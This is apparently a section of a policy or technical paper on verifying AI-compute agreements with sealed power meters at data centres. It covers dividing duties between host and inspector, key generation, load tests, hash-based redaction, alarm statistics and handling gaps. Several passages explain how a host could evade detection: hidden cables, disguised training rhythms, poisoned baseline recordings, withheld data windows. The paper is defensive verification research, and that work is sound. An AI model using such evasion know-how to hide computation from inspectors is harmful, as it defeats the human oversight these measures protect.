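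Local skill is a better reason to give the host a large role. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that international weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A verification body would struggle to hire enough of these engineers. It would need fewer if its staff mainly maintained power meters, which is work for electricians and measurement specialists. Host technicians could still respond faster to a fault, and they will open racks regularly anyway because AI chips fail often. But this routine access would also make tampering easier to disguise. Local skill is therefore a reason to let the host maintain the equipment under supervision, but not to let it decide alone whether the readings are sound.

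Host operation also helps in a dispute, as it does at a test-ban station, because the host cannot easily disown an incriminating reading that its own device signed. The verification body could guard against false readings in the host's favour by installing a second meter, with its own key, on the same cable. The host could also compare the two readings, which would make a false accusation harder.

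## Setting up and checking a host-run sensor at a data centre

Published proposals for AI verification describe parts of this job, but none of those discussed above covers every step from choosing a power meter's cable to replacing the meter. Practice at test-ban stations and research on warhead inspections can fill many of the gaps.

A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Scher and colleagues put the power use of one H100 at 700 watts, so the chips account for about 7 megawatts, and the rest goes to other equipment, cooling and losses. If an agreement lets the site run finished models but bans large training runs, the meter readings have to show whether power use rises and falls as it does in training, and whether the total fits the work the operator declares.

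### Four ways to divide the work

| Division of work | Who could falsify a reading | What the host must reveal | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host supplies and runs everything, and the verification body certifies it | The host, anywhere between the cable and the signing device | Wiring plans, readings and the equipment itself during certification | Low for daily running, high for the inspections needed to catch a false meter |
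| The verification body supplies a sealed meter and signing device, which the host maintains | The host, if it can get past the seal unnoticed; the verification body, if it hides a function in the meter | The same, plus access for installation and seal checks | Meters, spares and occasional visits |
| Each side fits its own meter to the same supply | Either side, but only on its own meter, and the other meter would disagree | The same as with a sealed meter | Twice the equipment, plus staff to settle disagreements |
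| The verification body owns and runs the equipment | The verification body; the host, if it can interfere between visits | Regular access to the electrical rooms | The highest staff costs |

In all four cases the host could also run chips from a cable that no meter covers.

Staff would probably cost far more than hardware. If the verification body ran the meters with periodic visits, a reasonable first guess for the cost is the IAEA's average of about $115,000 a year per facility. Keeping one inspector on site around the clock takes about five people, who would cost $400,000 to $650,000 a year at the salaries international weapons inspectors earn. Even that is small compared with the value of the chips, which is more than $300 million. Developing the equipment need not be expensive either. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their network recorder, a more complicated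 device, to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

A meter that the host supplies and runs is the easiest for a government to accept, but it offers little protection against cheating by that government. If the verification body runs everything, the host can dismiss an incriminating record as a forgery, as the Soviet Union could have done if the only authentication key had been American. Using two meters, one run by each side, protects both, though if their readings differ, the difference alone does not show which meter is wrong.

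The sealed meter is probably the best compromise for a first agreement between rival governments, particularly if the host may add its own meter. Host technicians can keep the power, network link and clock working without opening the seal, so the verification body does not need staff at every site. The procedure below assumes this arrangement. The additions in the last column of the table come from neither test-ban practice nor the published research, and nobody has tried them.

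| Step | From the test-ban network | From AI verification or warhead monitoring | Untried addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map every supply | Circuit diagrams that inspectors compare with the wiring | Searches for hidden cables and generators | Balancing supplies against loads |
| Choose and examine the meter | Minimum technical requirements | Shared designs, scans and dismantling of samples | The host picks which meters go in |
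| Seal it and make the key | Key generation before observers | An enclosure that destroys the key | Making the key only after sealing |
| Test it | Calibration and tests during a visit | Recordings of declared work; secret test sequences | A test load switched in the rhythm of training |
| Sign the data | A signature every ten seconds, with status readings | A counter on every message | None |
| Let the host review them | None | Hashes fixed before the review | A daily limit on withheld data |
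| Compare with the utility | Comparison with other stations | Use of electricity records | Watching for changes in the difference |
| Respond to alarms and gaps | Resending stored data | A test that combines many windows | A limit on gaps based on computation |
| Revalidate | Review after significant changes | New recordings of declared work | New chips wait for the tests |

### Finding every supply

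The host starts by giving the verification body a plan of every grid connection, generator, battery and main cable. Inspectors follow the cables and look for others. They can then fit temporary meters and draw up a balance:

power supplied = computing halls + cooling + other loads + losses

If the supplies add up to 10.0 megawatts and the right-hand side to 9.9, about 100 kilowatts are going somewhere not on the plan. If the right-hand side is larger, an unmapped cable or generator is feeding the site. The balance misses a separate hall with its own supply, so it does not replace the search.

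Cooling makes a single meter at the site entrance hard to interpret, so it is better to meter the cables into the computing halls and measure the cooling separately. Kimpson and colleagues warn that subtracting a fixed amount for cooling and idle equipment gives the operator room to hide work. The operator controls the fans and idle states, and can reduce the energy they use and put it towards computation instead.

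The example site might therefore have four meters, with one on each of two cables into the halls, one on the cooling plant and one on the main grid connection. The hall meters would also record power from backup generators that feed those cables.

The hall meters should be between any batteries and the chips, where they can measure the unsmoothed load. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a meter on a battery's own cable would also work, because a battery that hides the rhythm of training has to charge and discharge in the same rhythm. Batteries inside the racks are more awkward because the meter has to be closer to the chips.

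### Choosing and examining the meter

Two readings a second are enough to detect training only if the meter lets fast changes through. Some meters filter out changes too fast for their reading rate, which prevents false slow patterns but can also remove the regular pattern that training produces. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that a meter with a sharp filter of this kind needs about 3.4 readings a second. Four readings a second, each averaged over no more than a quarter of a second, would satisfy both conditions.

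Each side also has to rule out hidden functions in the devices. Baker and colleagues recommend using one simple, published design for all countries, scanning every device, and fully dismantling a random sample. They also recommend restricting what the devices can transmit and disconnecting many of them from the internet, so that nobody could send a sabotage command to thousands at once.

Letting the host examine equipment also gives it a chance to tamper. Under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors who brought their own radiation detectors had to send them 30 days ahead. The host had eight hours to partly dismantle them with an inspector present, and it stored them between inspections. In *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) call such access a prime opportunity for tampering. They assume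 that a government could defeat most seals, locks and passwords without leaving a trace.

The two sides can reduce this risk by having the host examine different meters from the ones it uses. Suppose the verification body brings 12 identical meters. The host picks four at random for installation, and both sides keep those four in sight until they are sealed. The host takes the other eight away and dismantles them at leisure. If the verification body had doctored one meter, there would be a two-in-three chance that the host would dismantle it. If it had doctored four, the chance that the host would install all four and dismantle none of them would be 1 in 495.

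### Sealing the meter and making its key

Representatives of both sides watch technicians fit the current sensors to the cable and connect the voltage leads. The seal has to cover these parts as well as the electronics, because the host could otherwise falsify the readings by slipping a current sensor off the cable, without touching the meter.

*CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) gives three design rules for Sandia's monitoring devices, which include door switches, motion detectors and cameras. Each device signs all data at the source. It numbers every message, so that a missing one leaves a gap in the count. Its enclosure detects tampering and then destroys the private key.

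It is safest to generate the key after the enclosure is closed. The device then displays only its public key, which both sides write down, and nobody learns the private one. As at a test-ban station, observers vouch for the key before a certificate authority registers it. Coram, Hymel and colleagues, who studied keys for nuclear safeguards equipment, stress the need to track which key belongs to which device. Four meters at each of 1,000 sites would mean 4,000 keys to track, and a mix-up could look like tampering.

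An enclosure that destroys its key will sometimes do so by accident, for instance because of a hard knock or a faulty battery. The meter then cannot produce valid signatures until inspectors return. A sealed spare on the same cable, with its own key, would provide signed readings in the meantime.

Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that such equipment should aim to reveal tampering, as IAEA seals do, because preventing all tampering is unrealistic. This is a sensible aim for a meter if inspectors visit often enough to check the seals. Between visits, they depend on what the device reports about itself.

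### Testing with known loads

The test-ban network allows a seismometer's calibration to be off by 5 per cent, which barely changes the estimated magnitude of an explosion. At this site, a 5 per cent error in measured power would be 500 kilowatts, enough to run about 500 chips, so a data-centre meter needs a much tighter limit.

Inspectors can check the meter's accuracy with a load bank, a set of large resistors that engineers use to test generators. When they switch on 500 kilowatts, the reading on the cable supplying the load bank should rise by the same amount. They can then switch part of the load on and off about once a second, imitating the power swings of training, to confirm that the meter does not smooth them out. A supervised training run on the site's own chips is a harder and more realistic test.

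The detection software also needs recordings of honest work as a baseline for what is normal at the site. In their simulations, Kimpson and colleagues compared each five-minute window with 5,000 windows that contained no large training run. Collecting that many from one real meter would take just over 17 days.

Even a small amount of training in these recordings can stop the monitor from detecting disguised runs. In Kimpson's experiment with a single chip, he added 18 five-second windows of training, a minute and a half in all, to the 28 minutes of work that set the alarm threshold, and the monitor stopped detecting one disguised run altogether. For a site meter with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the equivalent is about 50 windows, or four hours of training in 17 days.

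Inspectors therefore need some assurance that no large training run takes place during the recordings. One option is to split the chips, for those 17 days only, into the small, slowly connected groups that Scher and Thiergart propose. But the site might behave slightly differently once the fast links are back, so inspectors should add some later recordings.

They also need to be able to tell whether anyone has changed the meter since it was installed. Vavrek and colleagues propose putting a new device through a long random sequence of inputs and settings that the host does not know, then repeating the sequence later. In a demonstration with a gamma-ray detector, the repeat exposed two kinds of attack on the detector's software. Unlike a check of the program code, this method tests the hardware, software and settings together.

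For a power meter, the inputs could be test currents of random size. If *pⱼ* is the meter's reading at step *j* of the original sequence, *p′ⱼ* the reading in the repeat and *σ* the usual random error of one reading, inspectors can calculate

*T* = (1/*J*) × Σ (*pⱼ* − *p′ⱼ*)² / 2*σ*²

over all *J* steps. An unchanged meter gives a *T* of about 1, because the readings differ only by their random errors. If each reading has a random error of 0.2 per cent and somebody has altered the meter to read 1 per cent low, *T* rises to about 13.5.

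The host could record the currents during the repeat, so inspectors need a stock of unused sequences, each with its own baseline. A meter rigged to give false readings only under the site's normal load might still pass this check.

### Letting the host review the data

Each meter signs a block every ten seconds, or 8,640 blocks a day. A block contains 40 readings, the time, a message number and the state of the seal. The four meters together produce 34,560 signatures a day, the same number as a primary seismic station with one seismometer.

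Test-ban stations send their data to Vienna almost at once, but a data-centre operator may want to check the readings for commercial or military secrets first. Hughes, in *Review and Redaction-Tolerant Image Verification Using Cryptographic Methods*, describes the same problem with photographs from a nuclear weapons plant. The host wants to check them for secrets, but once the host has had sole possession of the photographs, the inspector can no longer be confident that they are genuine.

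*Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* (Benz, Tolk and Tanner, 2014) describes the Red Box, a device that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, was developing for warhead monitoring. The Red Box collects data from several sensors, checks that the data come from genuine equipment, signs them and passes them to the host. The host reviews the data, removes anything sensitive and forwards the rest, which it cannot change without invalidating the signature.

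PNNL and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment later built a simpler device that deals with the missing parts. Hughes, Boydston and colleagues (2023), in *The Hash Box*, put its cost at about $100. It reads all the files on a memory card, computes a hash of each, sorts the hashes by size and computes one more hash from the whole list:

*R* = *H*(*h₁*, *h₂*, ..., *hₙ*)

Both sides write down *R* before the host takes the card away. If the host later withholds the third file, it hands over that file's hash, *h₃*, instead. The inspector computes the other hashes from the files received, inserts *h₃* and should get the same *R*. In a trial, the researchers drew a small red circle on one photograph, and the result no longer matched *R*.

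For the meter, each five-minute window could be one file, making 288 a day, and the prototype has room for a few hundred. The sealed device would compute *R* at midnight and send it to the verification body immediately, while the host took a day to review the readings. A day's delay matters little when a large training run lasts weeks. The host could not rewrite the record after an alarm, since the verification body would already hold *R*. To protect the host, Cankaya and colleagues also suggest controlling when such messages are sent, so that nobody can hide information in the timing.

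The weak point is that the host may withhold some windows, and a cheating host would choose those that show training. It would have to withhold nearly all of them if it trained without disguise, but perhaps only a quarter if it used the best disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tested. A limit of, say, three windows a day would give an honest host some privacy but do little to help a cheating one. Inspectors could still read the withheld windows on site under the host's supervision, as Baker and colleagues suggest for sensor logs in general.

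The sealed device could also run the detection software itself and release only each window's score and average power. That would protect the host better, but both sides would have more software to examine inside the seal.

### Comparing the meter with the utility's

The electricity company has its own meter at the grid connection. Scher and colleagues note that electricity data are generally less sensitive than other intelligence and so easier to share. The company's totals are usually too coarse to show how power use rises and falls during training, but they can confirm how much energy was used.

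At 10 megawatts the site uses 240 megawatt-hours a day. A 1 per cent disagreement is 2.4 megawatt-hours a day, or a constant 100 kilowatts, which is enough to power about 100 chips and their share of the cooling. At a peak of 10^15 operations a second each and 40 per cent utilisation, 100 chips would need 79 years to reach 10^26 operations, but only about nine and a half months to reach 10^24. They would also be about six times the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities. Whether 1 per cent matters therefore depends on the limit in the agreement. Ansari cites a consumption of about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, for training BLOOM, a large language model released in 2022.

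Two untampered meters, each accurate to 0.5 per cent, can differ by up to 1 per cent. Most of that difference should stay the same from month to month, so inspectors can measure it during the load tests and then watch for changes. A sudden shift of 0.3 per cent would be more suspicious than a steady difference of 0.8 per cent.

The comparison has two gaps. The utility's meter does not record power from generators on the site, and a cable that branches off before the grid connection bypasses both meters. In many countries the State owns the utility and could order it to supply matching false figures, so an independent company's records are better evidence.

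### Responding to alarms

At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate per five-minute window, one meter would produce about three false alarms a day. With one meter at each of 1,325 large sites, the upper end of the 2023 estimate, the daily total would be about 3,800. No inspectorate could investigate them all, so a second stage is needed to filter out the alarms that don't deserve attention.

Kimpson and colleagues give every window a weight. If *V* is the window's training score, they calculate

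*p* = (1 + number of honest windows scoring at least *V*) / 5,001

*e* = 1 / (2√*p*)

and multiply the values of *e* together as the day goes on. The alarm sounds when the product exceeds 1,000. An ordinary window, with half the honest ones scoring higher, has a *p* of about 0.5 and multiplies the product by 0.71. A window with a *p* of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, so five in a row are enough (5⁵ = 3,125). One such window among many ordinary ones soon loses its effect.

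In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this test raised three false alarms. At its target rate of 0.1 per cent a day, 1,325 sites would produce one or two false alarms a day in total. The test is also harder for a host to blind than the first stage. If a host had mixed 50 windows of training into the 5,000 genuine ones, similar training later would still rank in roughly the top 1 per cent and multiply the product by about 5 or more.

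The product should probably be reset each day, because it shrinks steadily on an honest site, and after a quiet month even obvious training might take days to bring it back up. False alarms at real sites may also come in clusters, which the simulations did not include, so the false-alarm rate needs checking at each site.

Some alarms will have harmless, recurring causes, such as large batches of inference. Kimpson and colleagues also found that the power controller on an A100 chip produced its own slow rhythm, between 0.31 and 0.45 cycles a second. Inspectors could keep a list of known rhythms for each site, but an operator who knew the list could try to run its training at one of those frequencies. It is safer to treat a match with the list as a possible explanation that still needs checking. Inspectors would ask what was running, have a sample of the declared work rerun, and visit the site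 if the answers did not explain the alarm.

### Responding to gaps

The message numbers show which blocks are missing. If only the network link failed, the meter can send the missing blocks later from its own memory with their original signatures, as test-ban stations do after an outage. If the meter itself stopped, the verification body has to consider how much computing the chips could have done while it was off.

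A short outage at a test-ban station can hide a whole explosion, but a large training run takes much longer. With *N* chips, a peak speed of *r* operations a second and a utilisation of *u*, reaching a limit of *C* operations takes

*t* = *C* / (*N* × *r* × *u*)

This site would need 10^26 / (10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about nine and a half months, to reach a limit of 10^26. A meter that worked 98 per cent of the time, the test-ban requirement for most stations, would leave about seven days a year uncovered. In that time the site could reach only 2.5 per cent of the limit.

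If the limit were 10^24 operations, however, a host could reach it during a three-day gap in the sensor data. The permitted gap should therefore depend on the agreement's limit, and gaps at several sites should be counted together, since a host could divide a run among them.

There must also be a consequence when a gap grows too long. Under the control regime that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, operators switch off hardware that inspectors cannot verify, and inspectors confirm that it stays off. If the same rule applied when a meter broke, the host would have a strong reason to repair it quickly. The rule would also make an accidental fault very expensive, which is another argument for a sealed spare.

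### Revalidating after changes

A new grid connection, generator or battery should require a new map and power balance. New chips or a new kind of declared work should require new recordings, because the old ones no longer describe the site's normal load. Replacing a failed server with an identical one should need only a log entry and perhaps a camera image, because this happens too often for inspectors to attend each time.

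Timing matters more at a data centre than in the test-ban network. The infrasound station in Namibia apparently waited about six years for revalidation, which is longer than many AI chips stay in use. Large groups of new chips could stay disconnected until the inspectors had finished their tests. The host would lose money every day the chips sat idle, so the verification body would have to promise a quick visit, perhaps within a week.

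A meter that comes out of service goes to the verification body, whose engineers take it apart. By then the host has already dismantled its eight sample meters. The verification body examines the ones that spent years on the host's premises, and the host knows from the start that it will. Hughes and colleagues planned a similar exchange for the Hash Box, in which each device would go after use to the side that did not supply it. They kept the price low partly for that reason.
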